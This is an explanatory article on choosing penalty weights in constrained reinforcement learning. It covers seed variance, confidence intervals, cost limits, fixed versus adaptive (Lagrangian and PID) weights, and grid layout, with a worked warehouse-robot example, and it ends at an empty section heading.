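# Choosing a penalty weight for a safety-relevant learned policy: grid search, confidence intervals over seeds, and deciding when one value is better

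## Learned policies, penalty weights and why training runs differ

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a policy, which is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, a scoring rule assigns numbers to the results, and a training procedure adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained policies to drive a simulated car. A small neural network turned each observation, a list of 259 numbers, into an action, a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. The driving rule is stored in the network's parameters, thousands of adjustable numbers that are set by training rather than by a programmer.

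Many policies must do a task while avoiding some harm. A common way to train for both is to reward the task and penalise the harm, using a single number, the penalty weight, to set how much the harm counts. If the weight is too low, the policy does too little to avoid harm, and if it is too high, the policy may hardly do the task. Finding a good value takes experiments, and the results are noisy because two training runs with the same weight can produce very different policies.

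### Return, cost and the weight between them

An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to a finish or a time limit. Return is the total task reward in an episode. Cost is the total of the safety penalty events in it, such as the number of time steps a car spends touching a barrier. The people responsible usually also set a cost limit, d, the highest cost they will accept. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) average return and cost over 128 test episodes and call a policy safe when its cost stays below 25.

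Return and cost have to be recorded separately because either one alone can mislead. A robot that never leaves its charging dock has zero cost but does no useful work. Tetteh and Fleming found a similar problem on a simulated racing track. No policy completed any of the route's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes, and the policies with lower cost had mostly travelled less far.

Training, however, needs one number to push upwards. The penalised objective supplies it:

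J(π) = R(π) − λ · C(π)

Here π is a policy, R(π) is its average return, C(π) is its average cost, and λ (lambda) is the penalty weight. Each unit of cost cancels λ units of return. Suppose a shortcut past a loading bay earns 1 extra unit of return and brings 4 extra units of cost. Taking it changes the objective by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 at λ = 0.2, so training encourages the shortcut, but by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 at λ = 0.4, so training discourages it.

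The network begins with random parameters and acts for a few thousand steps. At each step, the training program records the penalised reward, which is the reward minus λ times the cost. A second network, called a critic, estimates how much penalised reward will follow from each situation. The program makes actions that beat this estimate slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely, then repeats the process with the updated policy. Tetteh and Fleming ran most of their trainings for a million steps, and Tomilin and colleagues for 500 million. Many safety methods keep two critics, one for return and one for cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this arrangement. Some methods also use an adaptive penalty weight, which rises while cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise.

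The simplest use of such a weight is to penalise collisions. In one CRAX task, a small robot travels between goals in an arena full of hazards, and in another it has to push a block into the goals. Tomilin and colleagues trained policies on both with a fixed weight of 1.0. On the first task the penalty worked well. Average cost was 10.2, compared with 100.4 without a penalty, and return was 27.1, compared with 36.6. On the pushing task, the same weight left cost at 150.8, six times the limit, and return was less than half of what training without a penalty achieved. The effect of a given weight therefore depends on how much reward the task offers, how hard the hazards are to avoid, and the units of reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, λ must also be multiplied by ten to keep the same trade-off.

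The penalty can measure things other than accidents. A cleaning robot rewarded only for clear floors has no reason to steer around a vase, and a designer who cannot list everything breakable may penalise how much the robot changes its surroundings beyond what the task requires. Nearly every useful action changes something, so a robot trained with a heavy weight on this penalty tends to stand still. Developers of language models subtract a penalty of the same form when they train a model for higher ratings, based on how far it drifts from the model they started with.

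### What a seed controls

A run is one complete training of a policy from scratch, followed by its evaluation. Every run uses random numbers to set the network's initial parameters, decide which actions the policy tries while it explores, shuffle the data and, often, generate the scenes in the simulator. A computer produces these numbers with a fixed formula whose starting value, called the seed, determines the whole sequence, so a different seed gives a different sequence. A program may contain several generators, and seeding only one leaves the others unseeded. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used machine-learning library, gives separate instructions for seeding PyTorch's own generator, Python's, and that of the numerical library NumPy.

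The effect of changing the seed also depends on whether training starts from scratch or from a pretrained network. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares several policies for a low-cost robot arm. The seed sets the initial parameters and the later randomness for the two policies trained from scratch, but only the sampling order and the noise for the two that start from a pretrained network. Five seeds of a pretrained policy therefore cover a narrower range of random variation than five seeds of a policy trained from scratch.

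Two runs can differ even when every random number generator is controlled. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its last digit. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most training, split a long sum across many lanes and combine the pieces in an order that varies with the hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026), an account of a fully auditable training run, explains that a run can repeat exactly on its own GPU and still differ from an identical run on another model of GPU. Runs can also differ on the same machine. PyTorch's documentation describes an optional feature that times several methods for one calculation and keeps the fastest, and because timings fluctuate, the choice may change on the next run.

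Training can magnify a discrepancy in the sixteenth digit. Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), found that changing one bit in the initial parameters led to vastly different final models. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) held every source of randomness fixed except the GPU. The learning curves stayed close together early on, then spread apart as small errors compounded. Once the GPU was made deterministic too, five runs coincided at every point.

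In a recent example, Tetteh and Fleming trained one method on the racing task twice, with the same settings and the same five seeds. Over the last ten rounds of training, seed 456 averaged a safety cost of 32.6 in one set of runs and 12.1 in the other, which put it above their limit of 25 in the first case and below it in the second. They did not isolate the cause, so rounding is only a possible explanation. Whatever the cause, someone choosing a penalty weight can't rely on "seed 456" to identify a particular policy.

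Making training more repeatable usually slows it somewhat but helps a great deal in finding bugs. It doesn't show how a run with a different seed would turn out, and five identical deterministic runs give only as much information as one.

### How one setting gives a safe policy and an unsafe one

Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this divergence because the policy gathers its own training data. A robot that happens to find a clear aisle early gets more practice in clear aisles, improves there, and keeps returning to them. Another robot with slightly different first moves may learn to squeeze between shelves and never gather the experience that would have taught it to use clear aisles.

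Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a trained agent to one laboratory rat and the full training recipe, with all its settings, to the rat's subspecies. Watching one rat in a maze is not enough to describe the subspecies. When they trained 30 agents by one recipe in a simple simulated maze, they found a large gap between the best and the worst. A penalty weight is part of the recipe, so choosing λ = 0.2 selects a distribution of possible policies, and each run draws one of them.

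Training runs that differ only in their seed can fall on both sides of a safety limit. In their driving simulator at medium difficulty, Tetteh and Fleming trained five policies using a standard method with an adaptive penalty weight and a cost limit of 25, changing only the seed. They tested each policy on 50 episodes with traffic held fixed, and the average costs were 203.0, 254.9, 214.1, 17.0 and 193.1. An engineer who ran only seed 789 would have reported the 17.0, well within the limit, whereas seed 123 gave 254.9, about ten times the limit. Training, unlike testing, used random traffic and some randomness in the actions. This difference may explain part of the general overshoot, but it cannot explain the gap between seeds, because all five policies went through the same procedure.

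Training runs sometimes learn different kinds of behavior. At the hardest difficulty, more than a quarter of the test episodes from Tetteh and Fleming's own method had no cost and almost no return, and those episodes were concentrated in two of the ten seeds. Passive driving is the likely explanation. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that these algorithms can settle on inferior policies without any diagnostic sign.

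Large differences between seeds also occur well outside robotics. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) trains a policy to assign doses in early drug trials, with a penalty weight of 0.05 on toxic reactions. Across five seeds, the rate of correct dose selection ranged from about 0.538 to 0.581, more than the test set's sampling error would explain, and the experimenters could not tell which of the two learning rates they were comparing was better. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward functions with three seeds each. The measured effect for one of them was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a single run could have supported a conclusion in either direction.

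### Measuring a weight over several runs

Experimenters usually look for a good weight by grid search. They list candidate values, train one or more runs at each, and compare the results. *OSIL* (2026), a study of learning safe behaviour from recorded examples, uses a typical small grid of five penalty coefficients (0.0001, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1) with five seeds at each, for a total of 25 runs.

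Four statistics turn a pile of runs into a comparison. An invented warehouse robot will serve to define them. Its return measures the goods it delivers in an episode, its cost counts unsafe events such as striking a shelf or passing too close to a worker, and its cost limit is 25. Suppose that ten runs at λ = 0.2, each with its own seed, give these average costs:

15, 17, 18, 19, 21, 22, 24, 26, 27, 31

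The mean is their sum divided by ten, which is 22. The standard deviation measures how far individual runs typically lie from the mean. To compute it, we square each run's distance from 22, add the squares (226), divide by one less than the number of runs (226 / 9 = 25.1), and take the square root, which gives 5.0.

The standard error measures how far the mean of ten runs is likely to lie from the mean of an unlimited number of runs. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 5.0 / √10 = 1.6. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, so forty runs would reduce it to about 0.8. The standard deviation would still be about 5, because extra runs do not make individual policies more alike.

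Readers of published results have to check what a "±" or an error bar represents. Tetteh and Fleming report standard deviations over seeds in their training tables, while Tomilin and colleagues plot 95% confidence intervals. For the warehouse robot, an error bar would extend 5.0 on either side of the mean if it showed one standard deviation, but only 3.6 if it showed a 95% confidence interval.

The 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. The multiple is 2.26 for ten runs and larger for fewer, so the interval here runs from 18.4 to 25.6. If many teams repeated the ten-run experiment and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean, provided that costs follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution across runs. This does not mean that 95% of policies have costs in that range. Only four of the ten runs above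 do, and three exceed the limit of 25, although the mean of all ten is below it.

### The warehouse robot's five weights

Suppose the team has trained the robot at five weights, with ten seeds each, and the standard deviation of return is 3 at every weight.

| Penalty weight λ | Mean return | Mean cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27.3 | 48 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 26.0 | 31 | 7 |
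| 0.2 | 24.6 | 22 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 23.4 | 18 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 16.0 | 6 | 3 |

The comparison between rows has to use return and cost as the table gives them, without the penalty. The objective that training maximised can't rank the rows, because each row had a different one. The runs at λ = 0.05 score 27.3 − 0.05 × 48 = 24.9 on their objective, and the runs at λ = 0.2 score 24.6 − 0.2 × 22 = 20.2 on theirs. The lighter weight scores higher largely because it subtracts less for each unsafe event, and a weight of zero would score higher still.

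Reading it that way, the team has three decisions to make from the table. The first is which weights are safe. At 0.2, the mean cost is under the limit, but the interval around it reaches 25.6 and three of the ten policies exceed the limit. The second is whether 0.2 is better than 0.4, given that their mean returns differ by 1.2 and single runs at either weight vary by about 3. The third is which of the five values to deploy.

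## Setting the safety requirement and checking that a penalty weight can meet it

A cost limit of 25 becomes a requirement only when the team specifies what must stay below it. At λ = 0.2 the warehouse robot has a mean cost of 22, so it meets a limit on mean cost. A limit on the cost of every policy that training produces is harder to meet. If costs are normally distributed across runs, with the means and standard deviations that the team measured, about 27% of runs at λ = 0.2 would exceed the limit, which is (25 − 22) / 5 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. At λ = 0.4 the limit is (25 − 18) / 4 = 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and only about 4% of runs would exceed it.

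| Penalty weight λ | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Expected share of policies above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 8 | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 31 | 7 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 22 | 5 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 18 | 4 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 3 | under 0.1% |

The estimate for 0.2 agrees with its ten runs, three of which exceeded the limit. It would be unreliable if the runs' costs formed separate clusters, because a bell curve would not describe them. In Tetteh and Fleming's driving simulator, for example, four of five policies had costs near 200 and the fifth had a cost of 17.

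How much the 27% failure rate matters depends on whether policies are tested before use. A team that tests every policy thoroughly and discards the failures needs about 1 / 0.73 = 1.4 trainings per usable policy, which is a modest increase. If a team instead retrains the robot every month and installs the result without such a test, it would put an unsafe policy on the warehouse floor about three times a year.

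### What the limit applies to

In published results, the mean cost can meet the safety limit even when a sizeable share of the policies exceed it. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) trained policies from recorded data alone and divided every cost by the limit, so a safe policy has a cost of at most 1. On a simulated drone task called DroneRun, their method had a mean cost of 0.68 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.18, and their table counts it as safe. Since costs cannot be negative, this mean and standard deviation are only possible if the three costs were close to 0, 0 and 2, so one of the three policies had about twice the permitted cost.

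The mean also doesn't show how cost is spread over episodes. Suppose one robot brushes a shelf 22 times in every episode, and another has no contacts in nine episodes out of ten and 220 in the tenth. Both have a mean cost of 22, but the probability that an episode contains a violation is 100% for the first and 10% for the second. If each contact only scuffs some paint, the two robots are equally bad. If any contact stops the production line, the first robot is much worse. If 220 contacts in a row mean that the robot has pinned somebody against a shelf, the second is much worse.

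*Saute RL* (2022) reports the mean cost and the 90% and 99% quantiles, the levels that 90% and 99% of episodes do not exceed, for a task in which a simulated car drives to goals past hazards. One method had a 99% quantile of 39 even though its mean was 1.02 and its 90% quantile was zero. Another method, which used an adaptive penalty weight, had a lower mean than training without a penalty (13.7 compared with 19.9) but a higher 99% quantile (83 compared with 68).

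For some harms, no positive limit makes sense. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, distinguish costs such as wear or battery use, where a low average is good enough, from collisions with people, where even one is unacceptable. They argue that for harms of the second kind, a limit like 25, the usual one in benchmarks, is a tuning setting used in place of the real requirement. Since costs are never negative, a mean cost of zero means no violations, and they propose training for that directly.

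Between zero and 25 lies the requirement that most engineers would write down, for example that at least 95% of episodes contain no violation. Training cannot easily push on that probability, because each episode either counts or doesn't, and a small change in the policy usually changes nothing. Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, convert it into a limit on mean cost. Let N be the number of unsafe time steps in an episode. Every episode with a violation has N of at least 1, so

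P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

where E[N] is the mean of N. If the mean number of unsafe steps is at most 0.05, then at most 5% of episodes can contain one.

The conversion is safe but stricter than the requirement. If a typical violation lasts 20 steps, a mean of 0.05 allows a violation in only one in 400 episodes, while the requirement allowed one in 20. Sun and colleagues accept that the resulting policy is more cautious than necessary. The alternative is to train against a looser limit and then count the violating episodes directly, which requires many test episodes and confidence intervals suited to rare events.

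### The policies that a fixed weight can reach

Once the requirement is set, the team can ask whether any penalty weight leads to a policy that meets it and still does the job well. If we plotted every policy the network could represent as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, the upper edge of the cloud would be the trade-off curve, which shows the highest return achievable at each level of cost.

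Points with equal values of R − λC lie on a straight line of slope λ, and higher lines are better. Ideal training at a given weight produces the policy at the point where the highest such line touches the cloud. If the curve is smooth at that point, its slope there equals λ. The weight is therefore the amount of return that the policy gives up for the last unit of cost it avoids.

The warehouse robot's table follows this pattern. At λ = 0.2, its five rows score 17.7, 19.8, 20.2, 19.8 and 14.8, from the lightest weight to the heaviest, so the policies trained at 0.2 score highest on the objective they were trained on. Moving down the table, the return lost per unit of cost avoided rises from 0.08 to 0.16, 0.30 and 0.62. The curve of return against cost therefore bulges upwards, and each row scores highest at some weight.

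Curves can also sag. Take a different robot with just three possible policies:

| Policy | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 28 | 40 |
| Middling | 21 | 22 |
| Cautious | 18 | 10 |

Under a limit of 25, the middling policy is the best one allowed, but no weight selects it. The fast policy has the highest penalised objective for any weight below 1/3, and the cautious policy has the highest for any weight above 1/3. At exactly 1/3 those two tie at 14.7, while the middling policy scores 13.7. A string stretched over the top of the three points would run straight from fast to cautious and pass above the middling one. The string's path is called the convex envelope, and training with a fixed weight can reach only the points that the string touches.

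Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, work through a case in which the whole curve sags. Let x be a single adjustable number between 0 and π/2. Training should minimize the loss, cos x, while keeping the cost, sin x, within a limit of, say, 0.5. The loss falls as x grows, so the best choice is the largest x that keeps the cost within the limit, which is x = arcsin 0.5 ≈ 0.524, where the loss is about 0.866.

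With a fixed weight c, training instead minimises

cos x + c · sin x

The second derivative of this sum is −cos x − c · sin x, which is negative throughout the interior of the interval. The sum is therefore concave, and its minimum is at one end. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If the weight c is below 1, training ends at x = π/2, where the cost is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, training ends at x = 0, where the cost is zero but the loss is 1, the worst possible. If c is exactly 1, the sum is the same at both ends.

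Knowing the "correct" weight would not help. The textbook theory of constrained problems assigns this limit a weight of c = 0.577, which makes the slopes of the loss and the weighted cost cancel at x = 0.524. But with that weight, the sum of the loss and the weighted cost reaches its maximum over the interval, 1.155, at x = 0.524, so the point the engineer wants is the worst one for training.

In reinforcement learning, an operator can partly get around this by switching between policies at random. Running the three-policy robot on its fast policy in 40% of episodes and its cautious one in 60% gives a mean cost of 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 22 and a mean return of 22, one more than the middling policy earns. Such mixtures fill in every dent, and Chemingui and colleagues' convergence proof relies on them. Their practical algorithm keeps only the last policy, because mixing would require storing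 one from every round of training. Mixing also suits only a limit on mean cost, since the mixed robot still runs a policy with a cost of 40 in 40% of its episodes.

A team cannot rule out a dent in the curve in advance. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking for one requires knowing the curve near the limit, which means solving the problem the penalty was supposed to solve.

### What the search for a weight costs

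Even on a curve without dents, the team has to find the weight. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the work this takes with a network that recognises handwritten digits and may keep at most 50% of its connections active. The penalty is a weight times the fraction of active connections. They started with one weight that was too small and one that was too large, then repeatedly tried the geometric midpoint of the interval that had to contain the right weight.

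| Training | Weight | Active connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search stopped after seven full trainings because 50.5% was within the tolerance of one percentage point. Missing the target did little harm, since all seven networks classified at least 99.96% of the training images correctly, even the one with a quarter of its connections. A robot would probably need more than seven trainings, because the search uses each result to decide which way to move next, and a single run at λ = 0.2 has a 27% chance of landing on the wrong side of 25. With ten seeds per step, seven steps would take 70 runs.

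In a second experiment, they trained a simple classifier on 400 points and required it to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights from 0 to 100. At a weight of 1, the average was 54%. At the next weight, 2.15, it was 75%, and accuracy had dropped from 99.5% to 74%. None of the 20 weights came within a percentage point of 70%. They then used the same 20 numbers as learning rates for an adaptive weight, and 15 of them met the requirement, with 84% accuracy.

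This is good evidence that the learning rate is easier to set than the weight, but weaker evidence that a fixed weight would fail. The adaptive weight settled at 1.83, between the grid values 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer grid might well have found a fixed value that works.

Their broader complaint is that a penalty weight lets a team loosen a safety requirement without having to defend the decision. Lowering a robot's penalty weight from 0.2 to 0.15 may have the same effect as raising its cost limit from 25 to 30, but it looks like routine tuning. A team that uses a fixed weight can avoid most of this problem by writing down the limit first and reporting every candidate's cost against it.

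Ramirez and colleagues also set out the case against their own position, and much of it is persuasive. A penalty is more natural when the quantity is a mild preference, a way to keep the network simple, or one goal among several, and no threshold can be justified. It works with ordinary training software, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge because it relies on noisy estimates of the cost, and the usual fixes add their own settings. A policy that satisfies a limit in training may also violate it on new data.

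They answer that the last problem affects penalties just as much, and that convenience doesn't justify softening a non-negotiable requirement. They accept using penalties for preferences. The warehouse robot has a firm limit, so by their argument the team should at least consider an adaptive weight. A sweep of fixed weights is still defensible if the team measures every candidate against the limit and finds one that meets it without giving up much return.

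### When the penalty stops the work

Some sweeps find no such weight. An early example, from 2020, is in Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, which describes sweeps over the penalty weight on three SafeLife tasks. SafeLife is a set of grid puzzles in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. Any pattern that the player disrupts, other than those its task involves, counts as a side effect.

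On the pattern-removal task, light penalties barely changed performance or side effects. Performance dropped sharply at a weight of about 0.35. Side effects fell towards zero only at higher weights, because the agent had stopped doing the task. Between these two points, both performance and side effects were worse than under lighter penalties. The geometry of the trade-off curve can explain a sudden jump from one kind of policy to another, but not this intermediate range. A policy that is worse on both measures has a lower penalised objective at every weight, so training in this range must have missed better policies that it had found at lower weights.

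Results on the other two tasks were no better. When the agents had to build patterns, no weight gave both moderately high reward and few side effects. When they had to reach an exit, they could have walked through sturdy patterns and left the fragile ones alone, but they did not learn to do so at any weight, and side effects remained substantial. A finer grid would not have helped. A team that gets results like these needs a different training method or a penalty that measures the harm better.

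A combined score can hide all this. The SafeLife sweeps used

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length / 1000) − 200 × side effects

where length is the number of steps taken. Suppose reward and side effects are both fractions. An agent that does 90% of the job in 500 steps and disrupts 20% of the surroundings scores 67.5 + 12.5 − 40 = 40. One that does 40% of the job in 600 steps and disrupts nothing scores 30 + 10 = 40. A table of scores would show the two as equal, although many people would accept only one of them.

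The score is itself a penalised objective, with a chosen exchange rate of 200 to 75. Choosing λ by the highest score therefore relies on another penalty weight that nobody has checked against a cost limit. The score can still be useful for detecting poor policies. Every agent trained to build patterns scored below zero, which is the score for doing nothing for 1,000 steps.

### Weights that adjust during training

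An adaptive weight replaces the search over λ with a rule that runs during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls such a weight a learned price of violations. The standard rule is

new λ = max(0, old λ + K × (cost − d))

where d is the cost limit and K is a learning rate. After each batch of episodes, the program measures the average cost, updates λ by this rule, and then improves the policy for a while using the new value. Here is how the weight might move for the warehouse robot, with d = 25 and K = 0.002, starting from zero:

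| Update | Measured cost | Excess over 25 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 55 | 30 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 40 | 15 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 20 | −5 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 24 | −1 | 0.148 |

The table also shows the rule's weakness, which is that it adjusts the weight too late. At the third update, cost is already falling fast, but the weight is still rising because cost is above the limit. The weight peaks just as cost falls below 25. Cost then keeps falling well below the limit while the weight slowly declines, and by the time cost rises above 25 again, the weight is too low to stop it.

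Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw these swings, or slow recovery from an overshoot, in most of the robot tasks they tried. Control engineers know the pattern well. The standard rule adds up past errors, which they call integral control, and a controller that acts only on accumulated error tends to swing back and forth. Stooke and colleagues borrowed the engineers' usual remedy, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes the weight from three quantities:

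λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The accumulated excess works as before and keeps the weight up when a lasting penalty is needed. The proportional term responds at once to the current excess. The derivative term responds to a rise in cost, even before cost reaches the limit, but not to a fall.

In the table, the accumulated excess is 75 after the fourth update. With K_I = 0.002 and K_P = K_D = 0.004, the new rule gives a weight of 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13, so it relaxes the penalty sooner than the old rule does. At the fifth update, the cost has risen from 20 to 24 but is still within the limit. The old rule lowers the weight slightly, to 0.148, while the new rule raises it to 0.148 − 0.004 + 0.016 = 0.16, early enough to prevent a violation.

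In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, the proportional term damped most of the oscillations and made the results less sensitive to the remaining setting, K_I. On one task with a four-legged robot, K_I values between about 0.0001 and 0.1 gave steady costs and fairly high returns. Without the proportional term, small values let the cost oscillate, while large values made the weight swing between extremes and reduced return.

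Later comparisons are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID and the standard rule, even after considerable tuning. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on a large set of benchmark tasks with a limit of 25, and concluded that PID spent less of its training far above the limit. But on the 20 navigation tasks, PID was over the limit on 11 and the standard rule on 6. PID does seem to make training steadier, but that doesn't guarantee a safer policy at the end.

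#### What the user is spared

An adaptive weight saves the user from sweeping over penalty weights. The user states the limit in units of cost, and training finds the weight. This added only about 5% and 2% to the computation per run in two timings by Ramirez and colleagues. An adaptive weight can also reach solutions that no fixed weight can. In the cosine and sine example, the standard update rule either circles the solution or gets stuck at one end, but with a strong proportional term, Ramirez and colleagues reached the right answer at all eight limits they tried.

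Sun and colleagues compared fixed and learned penalty weights on a simulated nuclear power plant that had to follow electricity demand while keeping two temperatures within bounds. With fixed weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the plant was out of bounds 37%, 9.2%, 0.39%, 0.33% and 0.49% of the time. With learned weights, it was out of bounds 0.15% of the time. Sun and colleagues give one result per weight and no spread over seeds, and the rise from 0.4 to 0.5 suggests that differences among the last few figures may be noise. The comparison does show that weights of 0.1 and 0.2 were much too low, and that training produced sensible weights without anyone specifying them.

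Chemingui and colleagues ran a similar test on DroneCircle, in which a drone must fly in a circle without leaving a safe region. Under a loose limit, their five fixed weights gave costs of 2.27, 2.21, 1.88, 0.08 and 0.00 times the limit, so none fell in the useful range just below 1. Their adaptive method reached 0.85. Its return was 0.65, compared with 0.52 for the best fixed weight within the limit, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best known return. Under a limit eight times tighter, the returns were closer, at 0.49 for the adaptive method and 0.47 for the best fixed weight. A finer grid might also have closed the gap under the loose limit, unless the curve has a dent there.

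#### The settings that replace the weight

An adaptive weight has its own settings. *Lagrangian Methods*, the manual for the widely used software library OmniSafe, lists the cost limit, the starting value of λ, its learning rate, and the optimiser that updates it, and warns that results are sensitive to these settings. A high starting value or learning rate can leave the policy with little return, a low one can leave it unsafe, and different tasks need different values. PID control replaces the single learning rate with three gains.

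These settings depend on the units of reward, just as a fixed weight does. If every reward is ten times larger, the starting value and all three gains must also be ten times larger to produce the same training. Stooke and colleagues fix this by rescaling the cost part of each policy update to the same size as the reward part. With this rescaling, training was almost unchanged when they multiplied or divided the rewards by ten.

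Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID gains rarely carry over from one task to another. Their controller starts with a target equal to the policy's current cost, lowers it smoothly to the limit, and corrects the weight using a running estimate of outside disturbances. They report up to 74% fewer violations than earlier methods. The controller has four settings. They derive a safe minimum for one, but the formula needs bounds on how strongly training can disturb the cost, which a user would seldom know.

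Programs often cap an adaptive weight as well, and the cap can decide whether the policy is safe. Chemingui and colleagues' method chooses among a few weights between zero and a cap, and during training it shifts towards the ones under which the current policy scores worst. They tried caps of 2, 5 and 10 on eight tasks, with three seeds each. These are the results for three of the tasks, with costs again as multiples of the limit:

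| Task | Cost, cap 2 | Cost, cap 5 | Cost, cap 10 | Return, cap 2 | Return, cap 5 | Return, cap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 7.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| CarCircle | 8.07 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| DroneCircle | 13.32 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

With a cap of 2, mean cost exceeded the limit on five of the eight tasks because even the maximum weight was too low. Caps of 5 and 10 brought all eight means under the limit, but the higher cap usually reduced return. If an adaptive weight stays at its cap while cost is still too high, the user should check whether the cap is too low before blaming the method. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that if an uncapped weight never stops growing, the policy cannot meet the limit.

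A limit of zero causes a related problem. The excess can then never be negative, so the standard rule can raise the weight but never lower it, and a long run of small violations may push the weight high enough to stop the robot from working. Wagner and colleagues describe penalty methods on such tasks as ending up either unsafe or too cautious to be useful.

A team that uses an adaptive weight also still has to decide which quantity to limit. The rule steers the average cost within one run towards d. If d is 25 and the final costs of different runs scatter evenly around it, half of the trained policies will exceed it. A team that wants at most 5% of its policies above 25, and expects a standard deviation of 5, has to give the rule a lower target, 25 − 1.645 × 5 = 16.8.

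## Laying out the grid and reading the curve it produces

A weight of 0.2 means little without the units of return and cost, so a sweep over fixed weights should start by putting the two on comparable scales. One simple way is to divide return by R₀, the mean return of policies trained without a penalty, and cost by the limit d. The equivalent weight on the rescaled quantities is λ × d / R₀. If the warehouse robot earns 28 without a penalty and its cost limit is 25, a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.2 × 25 / 28 = 0.18. The penalty for a policy exactly at the cost limit is then 18% of R₀.

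On this scale, the fixed weight of 1.0 that Tomilin and colleagues used comes to 0.68 on their navigation task, where it worked, and 0.39 on their pushing task, where cost stayed at six times the limit. The units therefore explain some of the failure, but probably not all of it. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) tested the effect of units directly in a simulated world with holes, and found that when each hole had a lower cost, training needed a larger weight to give similar results.

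### From two extremes to a grid

The team next finds one weight that is clearly too low and one that is clearly too high. One or two runs at each are usually enough, because the effects at the extremes are much larger than the noise. At λ = 0.05, the warehouse robot's mean cost of 48 is almost three standard deviations above the limit. At 0.8, its return of 16 is four standard deviations below the unpenalised 28. If a first guess is neither too low nor too high, the team can divide or multiply it by ten and try again.

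It helps to define in advance when a weight is too high. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep over weights of 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1000. The upper bound was the largest weight up to which mean return stayed above 75% of its unpenalised level. For the warehouse robot, that threshold is a return of 21, so the upper bound is 0.4, where return is 23.4.

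The values should be evenly spaced on a log scale, with each a fixed multiple of the one before. For n values from a to b, the multiple is (b / a)^(1/(n − 1)). Five values from 0.05 to 0.8 give a multiple of 16^(1/4) = 2, which is how the warehouse team chose 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Adding 0.05 to a weight of 0.05 doubles the penalty for an unsafe event, but adding it to 0.75 raises the penalty by only 7%. Equal steps would have given 0.05, 0.24, 0.43, 0.61 and 0.8, with three values where return is already falling and none between 0.05 and 0.24, where mean cost crosses the limit.

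After this coarse pass, the team can add values near the crossing. Mean cost is 31 at a weight of 0.1 and 22 at 0.2. With weight on a logarithmic axis, a straight line between these points reaches a mean cost of 25 at a weight of 0.1 × 2^(2/3) ≈ 0.16, two thirds of the way along.

Under a stricter requirement that at least 95% of policies stay within the limit, the mean cost plus 1.645 standard deviations must be no more than 25. This sum is 30.2 at λ = 0.2 and 24.6 at λ = 0.4. It crosses 25 at about λ = 0.38, so refining the grid around 0.16 would waste runs.

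Refining the grid stops being useful once the mean costs at neighbouring weights differ by less than the noise. Mean cost falls by 9 between weights of 0.1 and 0.2, and with ten seeds each mean has a standard error of about 2. Dividing that interval into more than three or four steps would make the curve look finer without adding information.

### What seed noise does to each search method

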